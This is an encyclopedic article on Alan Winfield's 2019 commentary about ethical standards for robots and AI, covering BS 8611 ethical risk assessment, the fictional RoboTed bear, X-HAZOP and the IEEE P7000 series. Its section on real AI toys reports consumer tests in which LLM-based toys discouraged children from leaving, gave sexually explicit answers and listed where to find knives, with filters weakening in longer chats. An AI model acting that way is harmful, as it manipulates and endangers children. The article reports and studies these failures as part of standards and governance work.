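# Alan Winfield's "Ethical standards in robotics and AI" (Nature Electronics, 2019)

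## The 2019 commentary and its argument

*Ethical standards in robotics and AI* is a three-page commentary by the roboticist Alan Winfield, published in the journal *Nature Electronics* in February 2019. Standards are documents that engineers use to make products safe, compatible or consistent in quality. Winfield discusses a type that was new at the time, which deals with ethical harms from robots and artificial intelligence (AI), such as deception or loss of privacy. By 2019, companies, professional societies and a parliamentary committee had issued lists of ethical principles for these technologies. Winfield argued that the lists were a necessary foundation but did not themselves put ethics into practice, and that standards were the next step.

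Winfield, Professor of Robot Ethics at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, helped create much of what the commentary describes. In 2010 he helped organise a workshop of two UK research councils that produced five Principles of Robotics. Those principles led to the working group that wrote BS 8611, the British standard on robot ethics, according to *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, a case study that his employer, the University of the West of England, wrote for a national research assessment. Winfield also chaired the group drafting P7001, a transparency standard for the IEEE, a large professional body for engineers. P7001 is the commentary's main case study, and Winfield states his role in the standard at the end of the commentary. The commentary is therefore an insider's case for a method, written when the British standard was less than three years old and the IEEE ones were still drafts.

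### Standards, certification and regulation

A standard is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. In *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, Winfield and Studley (2023) start from this definition, which comes from BS 0, the British standard for writing standards, and distinguish five types of standard. A specification lists explicit requirements, a test method gives a procedure that produces a result, and a standard practice gives instructions for an operation. Engineers can conform to any of these three or measure a product against them. A definition fixes vocabulary. Guidelines, such as BS 8611, offer information or options without requiring a particular course of action.

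Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The law often requires certification for safety-critical systems, and a government regulator then does the certifying or commissions it. Standards are voluntary, except in the few cases where regulation directly requires one, though a customer can also write a standard into a contract. An assessor can check a robot against requirements but not against guidance, which contains nothing definite to check.

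### From values to principles to standards

Winfield begins by pointing out that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which then listed 22,482 published standards, had separate ones for manual toothbrushes, electric toothbrushes and toothpaste. Winfield argues that every standard embodies a principle, often an ethical one. Safety standards are based on the principle that products should do no harm. The quality management standard, ISO 9001, is based on the idea that shared best practice improves quality, and the WiFi standard, IEEE 802.11, is based on the benefit of equipment that works together. Even writing down shared ways of doing things reflects cooperation. Winfield concludes that all standards are "implicit ethical standards".

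Winfield defines an explicit ethical standard as one that "addresses clearly articulated ethical concerns" and, when applied, aims to remove the potential for unethical impacts, or failing that to reduce it, or at the very least to highlight it. The last aim is modest, since a standard could meet it by having a designer write down a risk without changing the robot. His examples are BS 8611, on ethical risk assessment, which he calls almost certainly the first explicit ethical standard in robotics, and the IEEE's P7000 series, which then had 14 standards in drafting.

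The principles behind these standards had multiplied quickly. In December 2017, Winfield conducted an informal survey and found ten sets of principles, seven from that year. The three older sets were Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics (1950), Robin Murphy and David Woods's reworking of them (2009), and the research councils' Principles of Robotics. The seven new sets ranged from the IEEE's five general principles to the Future of Life Institute's 23 Asilomar principles. Their sources included a trade union federation and a Japanese learned society.

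Winfield found much in common among the sets of principles he surveyed. In his summary, robots and AIs should do no harm, be free of bias and deception, respect human rights, dignity and privacy, promote well-being, and be transparent and dependable, while responsibility should stay with their human designers or operators. The summary is fair but leaves out many differences. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019), a later version of the survey, includes texts that differ even in whom they address. Asimov's laws apply to the robot, while the research councils' principles treat humans as the responsible agents. The IEEE's 2017 principles were written as questions. The union federation wanted a ban on an AI arms race and a just transition for workers, neither of which fits easily into the summary.

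The count was also incomplete. Winfield later added a set from October 2017 that he had missed, and in a May 2019 blog post, *My top three policy and governance issues in AI/ML*, he put the number published since January 2017 at 22 or more. A month later, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counted at least 84 public-private initiatives that had produced statements of principles or values. Mittelstadt, too, saw apparent convergence, on principles much like the four classic principles of medical ethics, but doubted that it would do much for AI because the two fields differ significantly.

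Winfield's argument rests on the claim that "principles are not practice". In a May 2019 post, he wrote that Google, IBM, Microsoft and Intel had all published principles, but that it was hard to find any sign that these made a difference inside the companies. He therefore considered the charge of "ethics-washing" justifiable. He did not report a study of the companies, so his view of them is an informed impression.

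The case for standards also depends on the premise that a standard can do something a principle cannot. P7001 illustrates this. It starts from the principle that people should always be able to discover the reason for any decision an autonomous system makes. The drafting group then set out measurable, testable levels of transparency for five groups of people, from users to accident investigators. A designer can do little with the instruction to "be transparent", but can build a recorder if the standard requires a log of events before a crash for investigators. This is a good reason to expect standards to help, but in February 2019 there was hardly any evidence that they had helped.

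### The chain from ethics to regulation

The commentary refers readers to *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018), published four months earlier, for the larger framework. In that paper, Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka propose that ethical principles lead to standards, and standards lead to regulation. A standard gives a principle a structure that people can use to judge compliance or, "more usefully perhaps for ethical standards", to guide designers. Standards also "sometimes need teeth", they say, meaning regulation that obliges makers to have their systems certified. They take aviation as their model, arguing that people trust airliners partly because of tough safety certification and public investigation of accidents. They concede that their account simplifies a process with many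 intervening factors.

Winfield had held this view since at least 2014, when he said in an opening statement to a debate that "ethics need teeth" and described a path from principles to standards to legislation. Robohub published the statement as *Robotics needs to get political* (2015). The 2019 commentary is milder, treating licensing as one of four ways a voluntary standard might be adopted, along with market advantage, professional codes and public purchasing.

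Electrical wiring is a clear example of how the second link, from standards to regulation, can work. BS 7671, the British standard for electrical installations, is voluntary, but its publishers describe it as the most widely accepted way to demonstrate compliance with the relevant legislation, and tell electricians to work to the latest version. The standard details how to meet a duty set by law. An electrician could in principle prove compliance some other way, but has little reason to try. Here the standard supports regulation more than it leads to it, which fits how Winfield and Studley restated the chain in 2023, when they wrote that ethics "underpin" standards, which in turn underpin regulation.

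The same paper gives an example in which the link is missing. In Britain the Health and Safety Executive regulates workplaces, so a personal care robot in a care home arguably comes under its authority. Winfield and Studley point out that no regulator oversees the same robot in a private house, although an international safety standard for it exists.

### Is ISO 13482 an implicit or an explicit ethical standard?

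That safety standard, ISO 13482, also complicates the distinction between implicit and explicit. In the commentary, Winfield uses it as an example of a safety standard based on the do-no-harm principle, to support his conclusion that all standards are implicitly ethical. But in the 2018 paper, Winfield and Jirotka write that ethical principles may underpin standards explicitly or implicitly, and that in ISO 13482 the principle that care robots must be safe "is explicit but in many standards it is not".

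It is hard to reconcile the two by saying that the earlier paper is about whether a principle is visible in a standard and the later definition is about whether the standard addresses ethical concerns, because ISO 13482 does rather well on the second test too. The abstract on StandICT.eu, a European standards site, gives "the particular hazards" of new robots outside industry as the reason for the standard. According to ISO's catalogue entry, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the standard covers safe design, protective measures and information for users, for robots that fetch things, assist people physically or carry them. Injury to a frail person is surely an ethical concern, and the standard exists to make it less likely. Winfield's slides *Ethical Standards in robotics and AI* (2019), from a talk that November, even list unintended physical harm first among four categories of ethical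 harm. ISO 13482 is explicit by that list, yet the same slides show it as an example of an implicit standard.

The "explicit" distinction is more useful if it separates standards by subject matter than if it only means that the drafters used the word "ethical". ISO 13482 is about safety, while BS 8611 and the P7000 drafts also cover deception, addiction, invasion of privacy and loss of employment, which a robot can cause while passing every safety test. Someone who follows ISO 13482 exactly has little reason to ask whether a care robot misleads its user about what it is. ISO seems to be keeping to this division. The second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics: Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in 2026. It extends the scope to professional and commercial robots but remains a safety standard, with physical contact between humans and robots as a central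 consideration.

The idea of an "implicit" ethical standard is the weaker of the two. A standard for ammunition calibres embodies cooperation and interoperability just as the WiFi standard does, so knowing that a standard is implicitly ethical doesn't help anyone judge whether the product is a good thing. The idea is probably useful for persuasion, because it presents the new standards as an extension of what standards bodies have always done.

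The terms are also easy to confuse with an older pair from the philosopher James Moor, which the 2018 paper uses. Implicit ethical agents are machines designed to avoid unethical outcomes, while explicit ethical agents encode or learn ethics and act on it. BS 8611 is therefore an explicit ethical standard that helps people build implicit ethical agents.

### Objections from inside the IEEE project

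Two contributors to the IEEE's ethics initiative voiced doubts around the time Winfield's article appeared, though neither was responding to it. In October 2018 IEEE launched a programme to develop certification and a mark for autonomous and intelligent systems, covering transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. Late that month Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who sat on the initiative's law committee, disavowed the programme on Twitter, objecting to certification rather than to standards in general.

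"You simply cannot certify ethics," Calo wrote in a thread reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He added that claiming to do so gives cover to organisations that would like to move past AI's real social impacts. He cited privacy seals, which companies had displayed for decades. The US Federal Trade Commission had acted against one certifier, TRUSTe, for deceiving consumers by failing to re-certify companies every year, and had reached a similar settlement with another, ControlScan, in 2010. Calo wanted society to set the limits through law, as it does in health, energy or finance.

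John Havens, the initiative's executive director, replied that the programme was not self-certification, since a third party would judge conformity. That doesn't answer the TRUSTe example, because TRUSTe was also a third party. Havens also said that "ethics" here meant accountability, in the sense of whether a company was building what it had said it would, more than morals or cultural values. Accountability is a more defensible thing to certify, but this reply largely grants Calo's first point, and the programme still uses the word "ethics". His best reply was that certification and law are compatible, because policymakers often refer to standards. Matthew Stender, another participant, agreed that standards save legislators from starting from scratch, but then called them an "interesting alternative to national legislation", which is the substitution that worried Calo. A later review, *AI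 Certification*, takes a position between the two sides. It treats certification as one useful tool among several, and warns of two common failures: certification that is a symbol with too little practice behind it, and programmes that miss their own goals.

Marc Böhlen, one of the initiative's some 1,100 contributors and a member of its subgroup on well-being, supported its aims but had doubts about its approach. In *Industry standards won't give artificial intelligence a conscience*, an interview with Matthew Linares published by openDemocracy in February 2019, he complained of a rush to be first to market with a reference document while researchers still did not know how to make ethical autonomous systems. He gave the example of a care robot with a "why did you do that?" button, which Winfield's commentary also uses to illustrate transparency. The robot might answer only that it did what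 it was programmed to do. Böhlen said an assessor could tick the transparency box "in a cheap way or a deep way", and nothing in the planned checklist ensured the deep one. At worst, he said, the result would be "ethics whitewashing", with questionable products sold under a seal of approval. He also thought enforcement was unclear and wanted non-compliance to have consequences.

Winfield shared some of this unease. In the 2018 paper, he and Jirotka advise scepticism about companies' ethical claims unless the companies publish evidence, such as the membership of their ethics boards, and warn against ethical governance as a "smokescreen". Their main answer is to link standards to regulation, but this answers Calo only where a law backs the standard, as with wiring. The company then no longer decides for itself whether it has done enough, and the regulator has something to test. Without such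 a law, there is only the seal, and Calo's complaint remains unanswered. One of the commentary's routes to adoption, market advantage among ethically aware consumers, depends on the kind of signal Calo distrusted.

Regulation would impose the cost that Böhlen asked for, but if the standard it mandates is a shallow checklist, compliance will still take little effort. To prevent this, the standard's requirements must be specific enough for someone to fail them. P7001 was an attempt to write such requirements. BS 8611 was not, since it is guidance. Winfield and Jirotka thought guidance was perhaps more useful for ethical standards, but it is also the hardest form for a regulator to enforce.

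## BS 8611 and ethical risk assessment, 2016 to 2026

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611 in April 2016 as a guide to finding and dealing with ethical problems in robots. According to MachineBuilding.net's *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause account for robot suppliers, the drafters wrote in the foreword that nobody should quote the guide as a specification or code of practice, or claim to comply with it. This rule partly addresses the worry about ethical seals of approval, since no company can honestly advertise a robot as "BS 8611 compliant". Because the guide has no requirements to enforce, its usefulness depends entirely on designers using it to find problems and then fixing them.

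### How the standard works

BS 8611 applies the ordinary steps of safety risk assessment to a wider range of harms. Engineers list the hazards, judge the risk from each, and decide what to do about it. Winfield and Winkle (2020) give the standard's definitions in *RoboTed*. An ethical harm is anything that could damage people's psychological well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given the frequency and severity of exposure to the hazard.

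The 2016 edition centres on 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of privacy, loss of employment and anthropomorphisation (treating the robot as human). A four-page table gives examples of hazards, each with a risk, a mitigation, a comment and a way to verify the mitigation. In one row, the hazard is a robot's inappropriate "trust" in a human, and the risk is malign or inadequate human control. The mitigation is a model of appropriate human control, the comment is to design the robot to reach a safe state, and the check is software verification plus expert guidance. Designers must still work out what appropriate control means for their robot.

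The table is a starting point for assessing a particular robot. According to Stahl (2018) in *Pflegeroboter*, a German book on care robots, designers following the standard should review the hazards with the people and animals the robot might affect. They should also consider unauthorised use, foreseeable misuse and the psychological effects of a control failure, and for medical robots weigh the risks against the benefits to patients. They then reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" by designing out the hazard or, where that is impracticable, adding safeguards.

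The standard also recommends that a robot's ethical risk be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action. This benchmark works best when a robot takes over a person's job, such as lifting a patient, and is less helpful when there is no human equivalent. A talking teddy bear doesn't replace an operator, and a robot carer can mislead a patient into thinking it has feelings, a risk that a human carer doesn't pose. The comparison is also between single actions, so it can miss harm that comes from scale. For example, a flaw in a toy's cloud service can expose the secrets of every family that bought the toy, many more than an indiscreet nanny could.

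Verification is harder still. The standard lists six methods, including user validation, software verification and legal assessment. But its drafters acknowledged that an assessment needs a precise ethical specification for the robot, which may be difficult to obtain, and that different users could produce different results. Two identical robots that learn may also come to behave differently, so the standard advises designers and operators to have a way to identify such changes in each robot. The MachineBuilding.net reviewer called the document groundbreaking, but thought parts of it felt more like a draft than a published standard.

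### RoboTed, a fictional teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary toy inspired by the bear in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, tells stories, answers questions about them, sings and crawls. It has cameras for eyes and a cloud-based chatbot. Parents can also use it to mind a child remotely, by listening, watching and speaking through it. ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, would not apply because it excludes robot toys (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, *Robot Accident Investigation*, 2020).

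The assessment covers 13 hazards. Winfield and Winkle sort them into their own four categories (physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental) instead of using the standard's groups. They rate four hazards high, eight medium and one low. These five led to some of the more interesting design changes:

| Hazard | What could go wrong | Rating | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects the family | Medium | Explore a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
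| Deception | The child believes that RoboTed has feelings for her | Medium | Keep language that suggests feelings out of the chatbot |
| Over-trust by the child | The child can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices in it |
| Over-trust by the parents | The parents come to rely on the child-minder function | High | Remove the function |
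| Lack of transparency | Investigators can't find out what caused an accident | High | Build in a secure local data logger |

The child's over-trust can do harm in two ways. She may confide in the bear while her parents are secretly listening, or tell it something she is too embarrassed to tell them directly when they aren't listening. A clear signal showing whether they are listening would help with both. But Winfield and Winkle thought the danger of parents relying on the bear was serious enough to justify removing the child-minder function, which would make the signal unnecessary. That was an easy decision because the toy was fictional, whereas a real company would be giving up a selling point, and BS 8611 could not make it do so.

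Some of the changes conflict. To protect privacy, Winfield and Winkle want personal data in the cloud deleted immediately after use. Accident investigators need a record, however, so the compromise is to keep only the last few hours, and only inside the bear. That seems reasonable, though a hacker could still steal the log.

Five of the 13 hazards were missing from BS 8611: weak security, lack of transparency, unrepairability, unrecyclability and the "uncanny valley", the fear that an almost lifelike machine can provoke. The first two account for half of the high ratings, so a team using only the standard's list could have missed some of the bear's most serious risks. Winfield and Winkle call the list an excellent but not exhaustive starting point.

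Winfield and Winkle also call the assessment subjective and say it succeeds only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. Psychological risks are especially difficult to rate because there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust, and the risk may vary between cultures. A related weakness of the RoboTed ratings is that each letter shows how likely a risk is, with no separate score for the severity of the harm, even though the case for removing the child minder rests partly on the consequences. As a remedy, Winfield and Winkle recommend involving a diverse group of potential users, bringing in psychologists or social scientists, and repeating the assessment throughout the product's life.

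### Tests of real AI toys

Toys much like RoboTed are now on sale. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys and fully tested three. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The group tested seven toys the following year, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

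Several of RoboTed's hazards appeared in these tests. In 2025, two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving, whereas a bear that needs to sleep encourages its user to stop playing. Some toys also acted dismayed when a tester had to go, the sort of emotional display that Winfield and Winkle wanted to keep out of RoboTed's chatbot. Another toy listened constantly and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. In 2026, two toys listened whenever they were on. One of them, the Ropet robotic pet, also took unexpected photos, even in a mode that its maker says prevents this.

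The most alarming results have no counterpart in the RoboTed assessment. In 2025 Kumma talked at length about sex and told testers where to find knives and matches. In 2026 a stuffed panda from GoLabs gave "a detailed 10-point list" of places to look for knives. The panda and a plastic bunny from Alilo both gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. RoboTed also has a chatbot, but Winfield and Winkle considered only whether its words could cause false beliefs about feelings.

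This gap is partly due to changes in technology. Murray and colleagues contrast the new toys with Mattel's Hello Barbie, a 2015 doll that picked its replies from thousands of scripted lines. Current toys run on large language models similar to those in adult chatbots and share their inaccuracy and inappropriate content, according to *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a study of how children make sense of these toys. Replacing a script with such a model changes the hazards even if the toy looks the same, which is a good reason to repeat the assessment.

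PIRG examined finished toys, not how companies designed them, so its results can't show whether a BS 8611 assessment would have helped, but they do suggest that outside testing can help. FoloToy, Kumma's maker, suspended sales after the 2025 report, and a year later the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Alilo also promised a review, but its bunny failed again. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged in 2026. BS 8611 had been available in Britain for ten years when Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale there with no evidence of safety testing.

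### A disinfection robot in a hospital

The method has been tried on at least one real robot. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), including Winfield, studied the introduction of such a robot to the radiology department of a European hospital. They began with an ethics canvas, which McGinn (2020), in *Informing the Design of HRI Systems through Use of the Ethics Canvas*, describes as a practical tool derived from the Business Model Canvas, a template for planning a business.

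With the canvas, the team identified 49 ways in which the robot was likely to affect the main stakeholders and 11 ways in which its failure or misuse was likely to affect the service, and these led to eight mitigations. The team then applied the BS 8611 method, found nine risks that it considered highly likely, and proposed eight further mitigations. McGinn and colleagues concluded that the tools complement each other, because the canvas encouraged subjective, bottom-up thinking while the BS 8611 method gave a broader and more objective view from the top down. Winfield, however, had described the method as subjective three years earlier. Although every team uses the same list of hazards, the ratings are still a matter of judgement.

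The study shows that a team can use BS 8611 on a working robot in a real hospital, and can find further changes to suggest even after another ethics exercise. It can't show that BS 8611 was responsible for the eight extra mitigations, because there was no comparison group. A second session with the canvas, or another day's thought, might have produced as many. If the team had used the tools in the opposite order, the canvas might have seemed to be the source of the extra mitigations. Counting mitigations also doesn't measure whether patients or staff were better off. A fairer test would give the same robot to several teams, some with the standard and some without, and then check which of the predicted harms occurred.

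### The 2023 edition and X-HAZOP

BSI replaced the first edition in March 2023 because new types of robot and new ethical hazards had appeared since 2016, according to its project page for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*. The committee updated the hazard table, the clause of ethical guidelines and the clause on verification so that users could identify risks more easily. The new edition is still a guide. Its scope refers to a robot's whole lifecycle, and BSI cautions that the proposed mitigations may not be sufficient in every scenario.

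The 2016 edition of BS 8611 excluded "non-embodied autonomous systems", meaning software without a robot body. It therefore covered a chatbot inside a teddy bear but not the same chatbot on a phone. The revision doesn't seem to have closed this gap, the largest in the scope, because BSI's catalogue entry, *BS 8611:2023* (2023), still describes the subject as robots.

Another difficulty is finding the hazards. Safety engineers have proven methods for this and a legal duty to deal with what they find. Menon and Rainer (2025) argue in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* that designers have neither for ethical hazards, so what they find depends mainly on who is on the team. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) add in *X-HAZOP* that BS 8611 lists hazards but gives no process for identifying them. This is a little harsh, since the 2016 edition advised designers on whom to consult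 and what kinds of misuse to consider, though that advice falls well short of a procedure that two teams could follow in the same way.

Their solution adapts HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), an established safety method in which a team combines parts of a system with fixed guide words to produce "what if?" questions. The ethical version, EHAZOP, which they first presented in 2024, has eight guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Each describes a way a robot might depart from its user's expectations. Suppose a robot detects that someone is lonely and offers a video call with a relative. For "more", the team asks what would happen if the robot did this more than the user expected. One answer from the workshops was that people might begin to doubt their own feelings. The whole family of methods is called X-HAZOP. It also includes CHAZOP, which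 uses guide words to improve stories and plain descriptions of a robot, so that people without technical training can take part.

Menon and colleagues tried EHAZOP with five university researchers and then with 13 school students aged 13 to 17. Both groups considered a robot that gives medication reminders, offers video calls and coaches exercise. Most of the hazards they found matched entries in BS 8611, but three were new:

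- Erosion of confidence: users question their own feelings because of the robot's prompts.
- Cultural flattening: users lose touch with their own culture as they adapt to what the robot encourages.
- Lack of associative control: users' mental associations with socialising change, because the robot presents it as a cure for something bad.

The students noticed sooner than the researchers that some cultures value stillness and silence, which the robot's prompts don't allow for. This modestly supports including people other than engineers and academics. Of the students who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. These answers came from at most 13 people, and no group looked for hazards using the BS 8611 list alone for comparison. The groups had time to use only some of the guide words, and Menon and colleagues describe the results as a proof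 of concept without statistical significance. They tested CHAZOP separately, on fiction writers' own work, and have left a trial of the full sequence for later.

Guide words might have exposed the hazard missing from RoboTed's assessment. The question "What if the bear answers more than a parent expects?" leads fairly quickly to knives and matches, although it is easy to think of after the toy tests. According to Austen Rainer's website, *Stories and Computing*, EHAZOP can also be applied to AI without a body, so it could cover the chatbots that BS 8611 left out. However, it only helps a team find hazards. The team must still decide how serious each one is, and there is no agreed scale for psychological harm.

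## The IEEE P7000 series and the transparency standard, 2016 to 2026

In April 2016, the month BS 8611 came out, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which writes IEEE's standards, launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. It was much bigger than the British guide project. By early 2019 it had 13 committees with more than 1,000 volunteers, and 14 working groups were drafting standards.

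### The initiative and *Ethically Aligned Design*

The initiative's central tenet was human well-being. Winfield called this "a bold and political stance" because it treated robotics and AI as technologies for improving the human condition and not simply as vehicles for economic growth. Unlike a standard for the dimensions of a plug, a standard on how far a robot may manipulate its user requires engineers to agree on what the technology is for, since any limit puts the user's interests ahead of somebody's sales.

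The committees' first major output was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a discussion document that they revised after public comment. The second edition (2017) set out more than 100 ethical issues and recommendations on subjects including autonomous weapons, personal data, mixed reality and classical ethics. Each committee also had to propose new standards, and the P7000 series began with these proposals.

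The transparency standard grew out of one of the document's general principles, which covered how to ensure that autonomous systems are transparent and included a recommendation for a standard. IEEE SA authorised the project, P7001, in December 2016.

### What became of the 14 drafts

Winfield listed the drafts by number, but they fall into five rough subjects. By December 2026 IEEE SA had published nine of the 14.

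| Subject | Draft in 2019 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design methods | P7000, ethical concerns in system design | Published as 7000-2021 |
| | P7007, a formal vocabulary for ethical robotics | Published as 7007-2021 |
| Transparency and safety | P7001, transparency | Published as 7001-2021 |
| | P7009, fail-safe design | Published as 7009-2024 |
| Fairness | P7003, algorithmic bias | Published as 7003-2024 |
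| | P7013, automated facial analysis | Withdrawn by January 2020 |
| Personal data | P7002, data privacy process | Published as 7002-2022 |
| | P7004, child and student data | Still a draft |
| | P7005, employers' data on staff | Published as 7005-2021 |
| | P7006, personal data AI agents | No published standard; authorisation due to expire in December 2021 |
| | P7012, machine-readable privacy terms | Published as 7012-2025 |
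| Influence and well-being | P7008, nudging | Still a draft |
| | P7010, well-being metrics | Published as 7010-2020 |
| | P7011, trustworthiness of news sources | Still a draft |

Eight of the nine appear as published in IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects*. That list still shows P7012 as a draft, but according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Machine Readable Privacy Terms* (2026), the association approved it in November 2025 and published it in January 2026, just over eight years after authorising the project. The standard reverses the usual way of agreeing to privacy terms online. A person, or software acting for them, points to one or more standard agreements kept by a neutral body, and there is no agreement unless the website or AI agent accepts one of them. Both sides then keep a matching record.

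The clearest failure is P7013, on facial analysis. In December 2019 the committee overseeing the project discussed its leadership and prospects, then voted without objection to dissolve the working group, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #13 Minutes* (2019). John Havens, the initiative's executive director, proposed the motion. The members still wanted the work on facial analysis to continue, and planned to approach companies that develop the technology. By the next meeting the project itself no longer existed, and the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting 14 Notes* (2020) record plans for a new group. IEEE SA published a face recognition standard, 2945, in 2023, but its catalogue describes that standard in terms of functional, performance and security requirements, whereas P7013 was supposed to be about inclusion.

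P7006 probably lapsed. IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), the form authorising the project, gives an expiry date of 31 December 2021, and the project is missing from the later portfolio.

Three drafts are still officially active. IEEE SA's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance* lists P7004 as an active project, under an authorisation from June 2020. The news-source project still seems to have had no permanent chair in 2026, since IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development* names an acting one. The nudging project, P7008, dates from June 2017. IEEE SA's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* describes a standard that would require organisations to produce evidence of the steps they had taken to prevent harm from systems that influence people "by subtle means". IEEE SA's *New Standards Committee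 (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025) show that in December 2025 the association extended the project's authorisation by a year, to 31 December 2026. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Approvals* (2026), which cover June to September, do not include P7008 among the new standards. The lack of a nudging standard is unfortunate, given that some AI toys on sale in 2025 discouraged testers from leaving.

Nine out of 14 is a respectable rate for volunteer committees on subjects that nobody had standardised before. It doesn't show whether the standards are used, however, and several of the nine set out a process for an organisation to follow. IEEE 7003, for example, describes methods for dealing with bias when creating an algorithm, but a company could follow them carefully and still end up with a biased product.

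The series has also grown. IEEE 7014-2024 gives guidance on systems that try to imitate aspects of empathy. A companion standard, IEEE 7014.1-2026, covers emulated empathy in general-purpose AI that people use as a partner, and was published on 12 June 2026 according to mystandards.biz's *Standard IEEE 7014.1-2026* (2026). Both address the hazard that Winfield and Winkle called deception in the case of RoboTed, the fictional teddy bear whose owner might think it cares for her. IEEE 7015-2026, on data and AI literacy, followed later in the year. Newer projects cover generative and agentic AI in businesses (P7022) and trust between people and robots in homes, schools and other settings with children (P7027).

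### Why transparency, and for whom

Winfield gave two reasons for transparency. First, people who live or work with robots need to understand them. An elderly woman with a care robot should be able to ask it "why did you just do that?", or what it would do if she fell, to learn how it will behave. Second, robots and AIs go wrong. Driverless cars had killed people in trials by 2019, and software can do harm by giving a wrong diagnosis or unfairly refusing a loan. Without transparency, investigators may never discover the cause, courts and insurers can't settle who was responsible, and the public has no assurance that anyone has fixed the fault.

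Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who drafted the standard, published the fullest public account of it in *IEEE P7001* (2021), five months before IEEE SA approved the final text. They define transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. Including the designers matters because much of the information is paperwork that no robot could supply by itself.

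IEEE 7001 covers software as well as robots, unlike BS 8611, which leaves out AI without a body. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives medical diagnosis systems and chatbots as examples of the software it covers.

The transparency standard sets separate levels for five groups: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The levels run from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable), though level 5 is empty for at least one group. Each level describes a property, and an assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has it, without grading quality.

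For the public, level 1 means that people are unlikely to mistake a system for anything but a machine and that it identifies itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects, since its cameras may well record passers-by. Certifiers begin with documents showing how the maker tested the system, including a technical specification. At higher levels they may get a simulation, the source code, or everything they need to repeat the tests, including the source of the training data if the system learns. The levels for lawyers concern the company more than the robot. They start with certified quality management and add an ethical risk assessment, an ethical governance process, and full audit trails for all of these.

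Winfield and colleagues give the levels for the other two groups in a shortened form that applies to robots:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
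| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, with each adding to the evidence from the level below. A log of a robot's reasons is of little use without a record of its decisions and the sensor readings that prompted them. The users' levels are different kinds of help, and one can replace another. A designer may replace the manual with an interactive guide or a robot that answers questions. An assessment therefore has to list every user level that a robot meets, but only the highest investigator level.

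Road accidents illustrate the difference between the investigators' levels 2 and 4. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* contrasts airliners with driverless cars that carried only simple event recorders. Data from the recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

The drafters chose to make the standard too demanding for good existing products to score well. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system already had in 2021 or could easily get. The higher levels are steadily more demanding, and some depended on unfinished research.

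### Assessing RoboTed, and the meaning of compliance

Winfield and colleagues return to RoboTed to show how an assessment works. They assume its makers have accepted one recommendation from the ethical risk assessment and fitted a data logger.

The bear meets levels 1 and 2 for users. Parents can read in its manual about addiction, deception and over-trust and how to limit them, and parents and children can use an interactive online guide. The bear reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it powers up or wakes. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has passed a European safety standard for electric toys and its makers can describe the system and how they validated it. It also reaches level 2 for investigators because of the logger, and for lawyers because they can see the ethical risk assessment.

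This is a decent record for a toy, and a parent could learn a good deal from it. But it would not stop the bear from telling a child where to find knives, as real AI toys have done, because the standard measures how well people can find out about a system's behaviour, not whether that behaviour is good.

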